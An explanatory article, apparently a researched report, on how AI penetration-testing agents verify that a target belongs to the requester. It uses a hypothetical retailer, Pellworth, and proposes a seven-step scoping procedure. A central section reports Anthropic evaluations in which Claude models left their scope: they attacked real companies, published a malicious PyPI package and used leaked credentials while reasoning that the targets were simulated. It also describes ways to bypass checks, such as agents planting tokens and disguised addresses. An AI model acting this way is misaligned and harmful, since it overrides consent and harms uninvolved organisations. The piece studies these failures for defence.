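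Suppose Tarndale's directors agree in writing to a test of the subsidiary's website, but its IT contractor is away and nobody else can publish a token. Pellworth would have to open a support case and give a reason for the test, even though it has the consent that matters. It could start a test of the vendor's help desk without giving a reason, even though it may lack permission, because the help desk's name is under Pellworth's own domain. AWS asks for a reason only when the customer can't show control.

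AWS does ask about permission elsewhere, but it relies on the customer's answer. It tells users to verify before a test that they are authorized to test all the target domains. AWS's published instructions for coding agents that start penetration tests on a user's behalf include "always confirm the user is authorized". The coding agent would presumably ask the user, and an employee who believes that Pellworth owns everything under its domain would honestly answer yes.

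When it announced general availability, AWS said that the domain check "helps ensure you have authorization" and protects both the customer and AWS. Its security guidance also makes customers responsible for having permission to test "all systems that may be affected". These include systems other than the targets, such as the CDN in front of Pellworth's shop.

That is a fair division of responsibility, since only Pellworth can know what its contracts with suppliers allow, but it won't help the vendor while its help desk is under attack. AWS also recommends testing a copy of the application instead of the live version. This would avoid most of the risk to Pellworth's own customers, but it wouldn't work for the help desk because Pellworth can't copy the vendor's software.

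### Richard Fan's finding and the check-to-use gap

In March 2026, the security researcher Richard Fan reported that AWS's ownership check could be manipulated so that the agent tested a website its user did not control. According to *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, he also concluded that website owners can do little to defend themselves against such tests and depend on the safeguards of the company that runs the agent.

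AWS has probably fixed the flaw in the ownership check. Fan found five flaws but described only four, because the fifth was still unfixed, according to tl;dr sec's *Sandboxing AI Agents, Trivy Compromised, Pentesting AWS' AI Pentester*. This implies that AWS had already fixed the four he described, including this one. AWS's instructions for the check mention neither the flaw nor a fix, and IANS's July article doesn't mention a fix either.

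AWS says it instructs the agent to keep its attacks mild, for example by reading a database's version number instead of deleting a table. But Fan saw it sometimes use the command that deletes a table when a safer test would have worked. He also found that it copied passwords into its reports without hiding them. If the agent tested a stranger's website, the stranger could lose data, and the person who ordered the test could receive the passwords of the stranger's users.

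A domain's verified status comes from an earlier check, but the agent attacks whatever the name leads to now. A network block doesn't close this check-to-use gap, because it only keeps the agent from leaving the list of targets. If a name on the list leads to the wrong machine, the block still lets the agent through.

For a public website, a long time can pass between the domain check and a test. AWS calls the check a "one-time setup", and the record described in AWS's *TargetDomain* contains the time of verification but no expiry date. AWS's setup instructions describe a new check before each test only for private targets. AWS also encourages customers to run a penetration test for every software release. If Pellworth released and tested a new version each week, one check would cover 52 tests in the first year. By the last test, Pellworth could have moved the API, changed its CDN or sold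 the domain.

IANS recommends reconfirming ownership before every target and every action, and stopping the agent if DNS changes, redirects or untrusted content lead it outside the authorized environment. Untrusted content can do this because a web page can contain text that a language model mistakes for instructions. For the same reason, IANS advises customers to enforce the limits outside the model. George Gerchow, one of its advisers, wants controls placed where the agent "cannot talk its way past them".

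That place is the harness, the software around an AI model that gives it tools and can block its actions. Before a test of Pellworth's main site, the harness could look up the site's name, fetch the token file from the address it received, and allow connections only to that address. It could repeat the check every few minutes and stop the test if the file disappeared. The model wouldn't be involved in the decision, so a misleading web page couldn't change the result.

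A full check before every request would be slow and add traffic, so checking at short intervals seems a reasonable compromise. Stopping at every DNS change would also cause trouble for the shop, because CDNs often move customers between addresses. The harness could instead pause when the address changes and continue once it finds the token at the new address.

Rechecking catches targets that belonged to the customer when the customer verified them but no longer do. Repeating a TXT check would not catch the help desk, because it has belonged to the vendor from the start.

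### The checks used by Aikido and Pensar

Aikido and Pensar, which also sell AI penetration tests, rely on similar tokens. They differ mainly in what they conclude from a successful check and how easily they could repeat it.

Aikido treats a successful check as confirmation of both ownership and permission, whereas AWS leaves the customer responsible for permission. AWS's guidance therefore gives a Pellworth employee a reason to call the help-desk vendor before a test.

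Pensar looks for a TXT record and then for a file at a fixed path. Customers who can't edit DNS may use the file alone. Once the check succeeds, Pensar automatically starts exploring the domain to find pages and APIs. Pellworth would have no time between the two steps to remove a vendor's system from the list, so it should ask its suppliers before it clicks "Verify".

Pensar also advises customers to leave the token in place permanently, and reuses it whenever it verifies the domain again. This would make it easy to repeat the check during a test without involving the customer, but the token can still be there after the domain changes owner.

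## The Claude evaluations that reached real companies

AWS, Aikido and Pensar make customers prove they control a domain before an AI agent attacks it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, apparently had no such check in some of its own security tests, because it thought every target was fictional. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations.

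### A sealed network in place of a scope

Anthropic measures how well a model can break into computers before releasing it. These tests are often capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag, from another machine. Outside firms build some of these exercises, and the ones that went wrong came from a firm called Irregular.

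According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They could in fact reach the internet, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup. The prompt also set no limits on where to look for the flag, and the models had no list of targets or exclusions like those in Pellworth's scope letter.

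Anthropic was in effect relying on the sealed network to define the scope. If a model can't reach any outside machine, every machine it finds belongs to the exercise. Once the network was open, the models could also reach outside machines, but they still treated every machine they found as part of the exercise.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began looking for similar cases involving Claude. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Four of the six involved the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents. By the time it published its findings, it had made contact with two of the three organizations, and neither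 had noticed the intrusion.

The review missed some transcripts. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, along with a much longer analysis of the first three. By then it had scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

### A real company with the fictional company's name

In the exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions to attack the right target, without success. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name. It broke into the business's web application, downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories, and deleted a user's account. It stopped when the application no longer responded.

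In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise because the website had the right name and was reachable from the exercise network. A tester who attacked pelworth.example because it looked like one of Pellworth's domains would make the same mistake.

Neither of Anthropic's accounts describes an ownership check, so the effect of one can only be inferred. A token check would almost certainly have flagged the website, because Irregular could have put a token on every machine it built for the exercise, and the real company's server would not have had one. A check that only compared names could have made things worse, because a registration record with a nearly matching name would have looked like confirmation.

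Irregular could also have chosen a name that no real company used. A domain ending in ".example" would have helped, but the model was searching for the company as well as its domain, so both names had to be unused. However, an obviously invented name makes an exercise less realistic, and evaluators want to know what a model can do to real systems.

Anthropic later reran parts of the transcript with new evidence inserted, to see whether Opus 4.7 would still go after the real website:

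| Evidence inserted | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Registration record of a business several years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Banner in the website's output saying that access is not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The WHOIS registration record had practically no effect, because the model had already written that the company was real. The banner and the note both gave the model a reason to think it had no permission, which the record did not. Ownership lookups may still be useful to an agent, but an agent that interprets the result itself may carry on regardless. It would be safer to give the agent a plain result, such as "not authorized".

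Without prompting, Opus 4.7 questioned ownership or authorization in its reasoning in only 1.5% of the reruns. When the researchers paused the transcript and asked whether it was authorized to access the system, it said yes 75% of the time. They then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's production system, and the model conceded every time that the authorization did not. Coalfire's testers in Iowa could at least name a client who had hired them, although the client's authority was in dispute.

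### Fifteen systems that nobody selected

In the exercise given to Claude Mythos 5, a document contained instructions for the fictional company's developers to install a certain Python package. The package did not exist on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, so a stranger could claim its name, as with Pellworth's old campaign page. Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the fictional company's machine to install it.

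To publish the package, the model needed a PyPI account, which required an email address. At first it thought it needed a phone number to get an email address, and it tried and failed to get money for one. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted. Early in the run, the model noted in its reasoning that publishing on the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet around it was simulated, partly because the year on the computers was 2026.

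PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed and run it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security vendors, which routinely install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to get into the vendor's live database. According to Anthropic, the model didn't know this vendor existed when it published the package.

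An ownership check on targets probably wouldn't have caught this attack in time. PyPI accepts packages from anyone with an account, so an upload doesn't look like an attack on PyPI's servers. If the check had covered the package name, the model would have passed, because it had registered and controlled the name. The 15 systems then downloaded the package automatically, and no list of targets could have included them.

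The check could have caught the last step. There the model chose a particular host, the vendor's database, which would have had no token from Irregular. But by then the malicious code had run on all the systems that installed it.

A network block like the one around AWS's agent would have stopped the upload if PyPI wasn't on the list of permitted addresses. But many programming tasks involve downloading packages, so an administrator might well have added PyPI to a list like AWS's accessible URLs. To stop the upload, the block would then have to let the agent download packages but not publish them. A scope letter for a human tester can cover this with one sentence that prohibits publishing anything on a public service.

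### A target that shut down during the test

The third model was an internal research model that Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target was set to run for only 24 hours and shut down partway through the exercise. The model looked for the target elsewhere and reached the internet. It spent some time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a sealed copy.

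The model scanned roughly 9,000 targets. When it found live machines at addresses near its old target, it mistook them for other contestants' targets and treated them as part of the exercise. They belonged to unrelated organizations. The model broke into one company's application, downloaded files and installed a script to control the machine remotely. Later it recognized a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

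An ownership check should have flagged the company before the attack, though not every kind would have worked. The compromised machine was in a cloud account, so the address registry might have listed only the cloud provider, and perhaps listed the same provider for the exercise's own target. A token on Irregular's machines or a current list of the addresses in Irregular's account would have been better evidence.

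That list would also have shown that the original target was gone. As with Pellworth's API, this gap between checking the address and using it could have led to an attack on whoever held the address next.

In July, Anthropic found it encouraging that its most recent model had stopped without being told to. Later experiments make this look more like luck. When Anthropic reran the transcript from the point where the model had recognized the company, the model backed away within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might still have stopped later, since a long run offers many chances to, but an outsider whose server is under attack can't rely on that.

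The incident from January began in a similar way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target an address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable. The model tried to abandon the exercise, but the command didn't work because of another configuration error, and it tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. Here too the model chose a host that an ownership check could have flagged.

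In both cases, the harm began after the model lost its real target and looked for another. A simple rule would be to end the test when a verified target disappears. When Anthropic reran the transcript with instructions that let the research model end an impossible task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of finding its target unreachable.

### Operational failure or alignment failure

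At first, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". An alignment failure is one in which a model behaves in ways its developers don't want, rather than one caused by faulty equipment or procedures. Anthropic reasoned that the models had been given a false description of their surroundings and had arguably been reasonable in taking real systems for simulated ones. Exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target was not clear evidence of a mistake.

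Anthropic has since revised this view. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they said they believed. It now sees two alignment problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

The evidence for bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified such signs in its reasoning after only 1% of its actions. In other reruns, stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to say so but didn't significantly change what it did. It abandoned its original route to PyPI only when the output included an explicit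 statement that the host was on the public internet.

These experiments are limited because they restart a run partway through, when the model may already be committed to a bad plan, and because other language models grade the results. Anthropic still considers the open network the immediate cause and believes none of the incidents would have happened in an isolated environment.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts more weight on the environment. It calls the incidents a problem in the "evaluation supply chain" rather than four independent model failures, since the same partner had built all four exercises. The Next Web had also reported over the summer on three breaches at three AI labs that involved a single vendor. A shared vendor explains how so many models got onto the internet, but not why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had described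 as real in its own reasoning.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and Anthropic's employees. The agreement ran for an initial eight weeks from September, but METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Two other METR reports from that autumn cover different subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on a document that Anthropic wrote. The other, a November report described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is about AI research inside the company. Most of what outsiders know about the models' behavior therefore still comes from Anthropic, although it has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check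 its analysis.

In SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko argues that prosecutors must investigate if a victim files a criminal complaint, and must indict if an offense plausibly took place. This overstates the duty of US prosecutors, who can decline to bring a case. The UK offences require knowledge that the access is unauthorised, and Anthropic's staff didn't know at the time that the models had reached anyone. It is unclear how a court would treat a model that identified a real company in its reasoning months before any person read that reasoning.

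### New rules for evaluators

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company now asks of outside firms that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. They should verify before every evaluation that the network is sealed and confirm that the exercise can be solved. Every prompt should list the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. A monitor given this scope should end any run that goes beyond it.

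Evaluators should also word the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If somebody has misconfigured the network, the claim is false and misleads the model, but the instruction still applies.

Some tests need the internet, so sealing the network isn't always possible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise. The model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

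A written scope may not be enough in such tests. Anthropic reran the PyPI transcript from points near the harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The runs in the four incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, which is a good reason to have the harness enforce the scope as well.

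## How an AI agent could sort a list of discovered assets

Anthropic's new rules for evaluators assume that somebody has listed the targets in advance. But a penetration-testing agent also discovers systems that nobody listed, such as a forgotten subdomain or a server that a page redirects to, and someone has to decide whether the agent may attack them. Researchers have published several ways to keep an agent within an approved scope, but they mostly assume that whoever approved the scope had the right to do so.

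### A signed grant that the agent can't widen

In *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, dos Santos (2026) argues that the harness should enforce the scope in code. If the scope is only text in a prompt, an agent may follow a redirect to a stranger's server, and the operator may not find out until the report arrives. The paper examines NeuroSploit, dos Santos's own open-source harness, which works from a signed grant. The grant lists the hosts, address ranges and web paths the agent may test, the most intrusive kind of action allowed, and the start and end times. It also identifies the client, the operator and the copy of the harness it applies to.

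Under this design, an agent may take an action against a target only if all of these conditions hold:

```
     the signature is valid
AND  start time ≤ now ≤ end time
AND  the grant's one-time number is fresh
AND  the grant is for this copy of the harness
AND  the target and action are within the grant
AND  the target and action are within the operator's local settings
```

The one-time number stops someone from reusing an old grant. An action has to fit both the grant and the local settings, so the operator can narrow the client's scope but not widen it. If Pellworth's grant lists only pellworth.example and the agent discovers api.pellworth.example, the agent can't add the API to the scope, however sure it is that Pellworth owns it.

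Dos Santos ran six short tests of the grant on a September 2026 version of the harness. The harness accepted a valid grant, refused one he had altered and one signed with the wrong key, and flagged an expired one. It also removed a host outside the grant from the agent's list. In the sixth test, the main target was outside the grant. The harness should have refused to start, but it gathered information about the target and logged the start of the test as allowed.

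This gap is risky because a person usually types in the main target. If a Pellworth employee left out an "l" and entered pelworth.example, the harness could start work on a stranger's website even though the grant didn't cover it. Dos Santos reports the gap and calls it the first thing to fix.

He also specifies harder tests, including a newly discovered subdomain, an alias that leads to an outside host, and a DNS change during a run. The harness should deny the agent access in all three cases, but he reports no results for them, and these are the tests that matter most for Pellworth's API, help desk and shop. His longest published run, against a public practice website, didn't use a grant. He found no signed, enforced scope in four other systems he reviewed, but he did the review alone and read only the paper for two of them.

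*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) gives the example of a client who permits tests of "all subdomains" of a domain, one of which turns out to be an alias for a third-party CDN. It proposes translating domain patterns into targets that software can check during the test, such as destination addresses and ports. Somebody then has to decide whether the agent may test the CDN before the agent reaches it. But a single CDN address and port may serve hundreds of shops, so a list of them can't separate Pellworth's shop from the others. The formal contract also has no separate time condition, so it couldn't by itself end a permission when an address passed to another tenant.

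### A classifier for unclear cases

Dos Santos (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, suggests using a small classifier to judge whether each new asset is in scope. The classifier receives a yes/no question and returns the probability that the answer is yes. In his example, the client permits all subdomains of example.com except staging.example.com, and the agent finds internal-staging.example.com. The classifier might return 0.55, and the harness would then ask a person.

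He hasn't tested this proposal. The paper's main experiment was one run with the classifier and one without, both on a practice shop on a local machine, and it measured how the harness judged vulnerabilities.

Dos Santos points out that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, whereas a language model might interpret a wildcard differently between calls. Ordinary code is just as consistent, and here it gives a definite answer. The name matches the wildcard and isn't the excluded name, so the scope covers it. Only the client can say whether they meant to exclude every staging server, and a score of 0.55 is a useful signal to ask them.

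It is harder to justify letting the agent go ahead on a high score. The paper works out when a harness should act on a probability by comparing the expected costs, and although dos Santos applies this to vulnerability reports, it works for scope too. Let *p* be the probability that the test is authorized, *D* the cost of attacking the wrong system, and *R* the cost of asking a person. Going ahead without asking is cheaper only if

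(1 − *p*) × *D* < *R*, which means *p* > 1 − *R*/*D*.

Dos Santos puts the cost of a ten-minute human review at $15. If attacking the wrong system would cost $15,000, the harness should skip the review only when *p* is above 0.999. The two classifiers he discusses had published probabilities that were off by about 8 and 25 percentage points on average, on tasks unrelated to penetration testing. Neither is nearly accurate enough for a cutoff of 0.999. Even a correct 0.999 would only be a prediction that the owner had consented, and a stranger whose server went down would not accept that in place of actual consent.

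### Scope as text in a prompt

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) relied on a prompt, with people as a backup. They compared ten professional testers with several AI agents on a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 address ranges. Their own system, ARTEMIS, divides the work among several agents. One version found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second overall.

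The prompt listed the address ranges and told the agents not to access or test anything outside them. A member of the research team watched each agent throughout and could stop it by ending the program, shutting down the machine or cutting its network connection. Someone from the university's IT department watched the network logs at the same time. The researchers counted any contact with third-party vendors or cloud providers as out of scope, and they saw none.

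This is encouraging, but few of the agents had much chance to go out of scope. Two refused the task, a third got stuck early on, and another finished in under 20 minutes. Only the two versions of ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours. Address ranges are also an easier scope to follow than domain names, since an agent only has to compare numbers. One version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour, so paying someone to watch it full-time might well cost more than running the agent.

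In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) instructed their agents to treat the prompt as the scope declaration and not to ask the user for clarification. This was safe in their experiments because each target was an isolated copy of a practice shop and the agent received only the address of a proxy in front of it. On Pellworth's systems, the same instruction would stop an agent from asking who runs the help desk.

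The experiments tested how agents cope with false information from a target, which also matters for ownership. The researchers altered some of the shop's replies before the agents saw them. In one version, a successful database attack appeared to have failed. Agents based on five different models confirmed and correctly reported this flaw in 44% of runs with unaltered replies but in none with altered ones, although the flaw was still there and the prompt had warned them not to trust the target's replies. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether a website can mislead an agent about who runs it. But Pellworth's help desk, which has Pellworth's logo and colors on a vendor's software, could do so without anyone intending it.

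### Enforcing a scope and checking who approved it

All of these safeguards compare what an agent does with what somebody has approved. Dos Santos assumes the client has already given written authorization. The university study didn't need to investigate permission because the university's own IT staff took part.

Suppose Pellworth's security manager signs a grant that lists the company's help desk, help.pellworth.example. The signature and dates are valid, so even a harness with no bugs would let the agent attack the vendor's software and would log the attack as authorized.

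A better signature would help only a little. NeuroSploit signs grants with a secret key that the harness also needs in order to check them, so a valid signature shows only that someone with the key made the grant, possibly the testing company itself. Dos Santos recommends that the client keep a private key and give the harness only the matching public key. The signature would then show that the grant came from someone with Pellworth's key, but not that Pellworth could give permission on the vendor's behalf.

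### A procedure in seven steps

An agent could check a list of assets before the harness starts enforcing it. The steps below require only lookups, the requester's documents and a request for one small file, so the agent can complete them without testing any of the assets.

1. Resolve the name. Look up its DNS records, follow every alias to the end, and save each name and address with the time of the lookup.
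2. Look up the holder of the address in the registry. Note whether it is the requester, a cloud or hosting company, a CDN or somebody else.
3. Look for proof of control. This can be a token at that exact name, a token file fetched from the address in step 1, or a current list of addresses from the requester's cloud account. Proof for the parent domain isn't enough.
4. Match the asset to the scope letter. Check the exclusions first, then the name, address, dates and methods. Confirm that the signatory may approve tests for the company that signed.
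5. Identify other operators. List every other organization whose systems the test would touch. For each one, find a published rule that allows the test or get written consent.
6. Decide on a verdict, and then on an action.
7. Repeat the checks just before the test, at short intervals during it, and whenever the name or address changes. Pause the test until the new result is in.

An asset is *owned* if the requester runs everything the test would reach and *shared* if the requester runs only part of it. It is *third-party* if someone else runs it, and *unknown* if the evidence is missing or contradictory.

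The verdict and the action are separate because ownership alone doesn't determine whether a test is allowed. Pellworth could have the help desk tested if the vendor agreed, but its own main site would be off-limits at noon because the scope letter allows tests only at night.

Unknown assets have to stay off-limits until somebody finds better evidence. Otherwise, an agent under pressure to finish a task may settle its doubts in whatever way lets it continue, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it attacked a real company that shared a fictional company's name.

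### The procedure applied to Pellworth

Suppose the scope letter for November lists only the main site and excludes the help desk and the payment page. Pellworth's security manager nevertheless asks the agent to test "everything we have on the internet". The agent might reach these results:

| Asset | Evidence | What it proves | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main site | The address is in Pellworth's own block, the token file is there, and the letter lists the site | Pellworth runs the site and has approved the test | Owned | Test on the nights in the letter |
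| Shop | The alias leads to a CDN, and the token file comes back through it | Pellworth controls the pages, and the CDN runs the machines that answer | Shared | Add it to the letter and follow the CDN's rules, or get the address of Pellworth's own server and check that |
| API | The registry lists a cloud provider, and Pellworth's cloud account lists the address today | Pellworth currently rents the virtual server | Shared | Add it to the letter, follow the provider's rules and check again just before the test |
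| Help desk | The token record is there, but the alias leads to a vendor | Pellworth controls the name, and the vendor runs the software | Third-party | Don't test unless Pellworth changes the letter and the vendor consents |
| Payment page | The alias leads to a payment processor | The processor runs the page | Third-party | Don't test, but ask the processor for evidence of its own scans |
| Old campaign | The alias leads to a web service where Pellworth has no account | Pellworth controls the name but not what appears there | Third-party | Don't test, but report the alias so that Pellworth can delete it |
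| Subsidiary | The registry lists a hosting company, and there is no token | Nothing about who may permit a test | Unknown | Ask Tarndale's directors, its IT contractor and the hosting company |
| Similar name | The name differs by one letter, and there is no token | Nothing that connects it to Pellworth | Unknown | Don't test, but tell the security manager in case it is a fraud |

Only the main site is ready to test. The API needs little more than an updated letter, because the cloud provider has already published its rules. The shop may take longer if the CDN hasn't published its rules.

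The help desk passes the token check in step 3, and the agent considers the vendor only in step 5, so it needs both steps.

The agent would have to ask someone at Pellworth or check a list of suppliers to learn that the account for the old campaign page is closed.

Neither the subsidiary, Tarndale, nor the similarly named pelworth.example is a legitimate target now, but Tarndale could become one within days if its directors agree. The agent doesn't need to find out who owns pelworth.example, because its owner, whoever that is, hasn't consented to a test.

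### An agent that publishes its own token

The token check has a weakness when the agent can edit DNS. Suppose Pellworth gives an agent access to its DNS account to delete old aliases. The agent can then request a token for help.pellworth.example, publish it and report that the name has passed. The scanning company has no reason to object, even though nobody at Pellworth has decided that the name should be scanned.

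The token still proves that the requester has access. Publishing it has usually involved a DNS administrator, if only for the single click that AWS's check can require, but an agent with DNS credentials can publish it without an administrator.

An agent could also gain access through the attack itself. If it breaks into a web server, it can often write a token file there. A harness that later checked for the file would find it, even on a stranger's machine. A proof should therefore count only if someone other than the agent placed it on the target before the agent's first attack.

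Pellworth can arrange this by keeping the two jobs apart. The agent that runs the tests shouldn't have credentials for the DNS account, registry account or web servers. The harness should block attacks on a new address until the check has passed, so the agent can't break in and plant the proof. If another agent manages DNS, a person should approve any record that permits a security test.

Signed grants need the same precaution. If they are signed with a shared secret key, an agent that read the harness's files could sign itself a wider scope. If the client keeps the private key, as dos Santos recommends, the harness has no signing key for the agent to find.

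### Owners who can't edit DNS

If agents refused every target without a token, they would turn away people who are entitled to order a test, such as the bakery's manager or a developer whose app runs on Supabase. The bakery's freelance designer could pass the check in minutes, even without the authority to order one.

The procedure reduces this problem by accepting several kinds of proof. It also classifies an asset with a missing token as unknown until someone looks into it. The manager could ask the designer to upload a file, or ask the hosting company to confirm in writing whose account it is. An employee of the testing company could also call the bakery on a number that didn't come from the requester.

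Tokens are also impractical for some large networks. The university's 8,000 machines included embedded systems and other connected devices, many of which probably had nowhere to put a token file. The IT department's involvement in the test was better evidence of permission than thousands of tokens would have been.

Manual checks still take time, and a small firm in a hurry may switch to a tool that requires no proof of ownership. A day's wait seems reasonable before a penetration test that could take a website down. For a superficial scan of a site's encryption or headers, a service can skip that proof, as Snyk does.

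### Tools that run without a vendor's check

Anyone can download a port scanner and point it at Pellworth. The professionals in Lin and colleagues' study used freely available tools such as nmap, masscan and sqlmap. The researchers also published ARTEMIS, and NeuroSploit is open source, so a user could delete the scope check.

AI developers could in principle stop some misuse by training their models to refuse. In the university study, two existing agent systems, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models but didn't refuse, which Lin and colleagues attribute to differences in the surrounding software and prompts. A determined user can therefore probably get past a refusal.

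An ownership check is for people who have permission to test some systems and are about to test the wrong one, which is how most mistakes at Pellworth would happen. It won't stop someone who sets out to attack Pellworth. A check in a local harness can help authorized testers as much as a scanning company's check does, as long as it is on by default.

The check also has to cover every tool the agent can use. An agent with a command line can write its own scanner in a few lines of code, and a check built into a different scanning tool would not apply to that scanner's traffic. Dos Santos acknowledges that NeuroSploit only partly confines the commands its agents write. The safest place for the check is the network connection, because all of the agent's traffic has to go through it.

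### Dividing the work between code, a model and a person

Ordinary code should do the lookups, compare names, addresses and dates, and block the traffic. These tasks have exact answers, and someone can disguise an address in ways that would confuse a language model. For example, 192.0.2.10 can be written as the number 3221225994. In a link that begins with pellworth.example@203.0.113.9, everything before the @ sign is only a user name, and the link leads to 203.0.113.9. Code can convert addresses to one standard form before comparing them. Dos Santos includes both tricks among the tests a harness should pass.

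Code should also apply the final rule, which can be as simple as refusing the test if anyone's permission is missing.

A language model is better suited to reading and writing. If a scope letter permits tests of "the customer portal, but nothing the warehouse staff rely on", a model could work out which assets that might mean. It could also notice that a login page in Pellworth's colors shows the error messages of a well-known help-desk product, and draft the email to the vendor.

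The model should be able to make a result stricter but never more lenient. Dos Santos uses a similar rule for vulnerability reports, where the classifier can lower the harness's confidence in a finding but can't restore one that fixed code has rejected. He admits that the classifier may then suppress real findings. With scope, the equivalent mistake is to ask an unnecessary question or leave a server untested. That takes some of Pellworth's time or leaves a flaw undiscovered, but it doesn't harm a stranger. If a page were falsely labeled as Pellworth's, the model still couldn't add it to the scope.

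The agent has to leave questions of authority and consent to people, who must find out whether the head of IT may approve a test of the shop and whether Tarndale's directors agree to a test of their website. Only the vendor can consent to a test of the help desk. In dos Santos's case study, fixed code settled about 40% of the decisions about vulnerabilities, and none of the rest needed a person. Decisions about scope would probably need people more often, because an agent can usually find proof of a vulnerability on the target itself, but not proof of consent.

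A large company may have thousands of assets, and an employee who had to approve each one would soon stop reading the evidence. The agent can group the assets by operator and ask one question about all forty names at one vendor. It should show the employee the alias and the registry record along with its conclusion, so that the employee can spot a mistake.

The harness should also save the evidence behind each verdict and the name of whoever approved the test. Each entry in dos Santos's log contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an entry later breaks the chain. The log records refusals as well as actions. If the help-desk vendor noticed strange traffic during the November test, Pellworth could check whether its agent had sent the traffic and who had approved the test.
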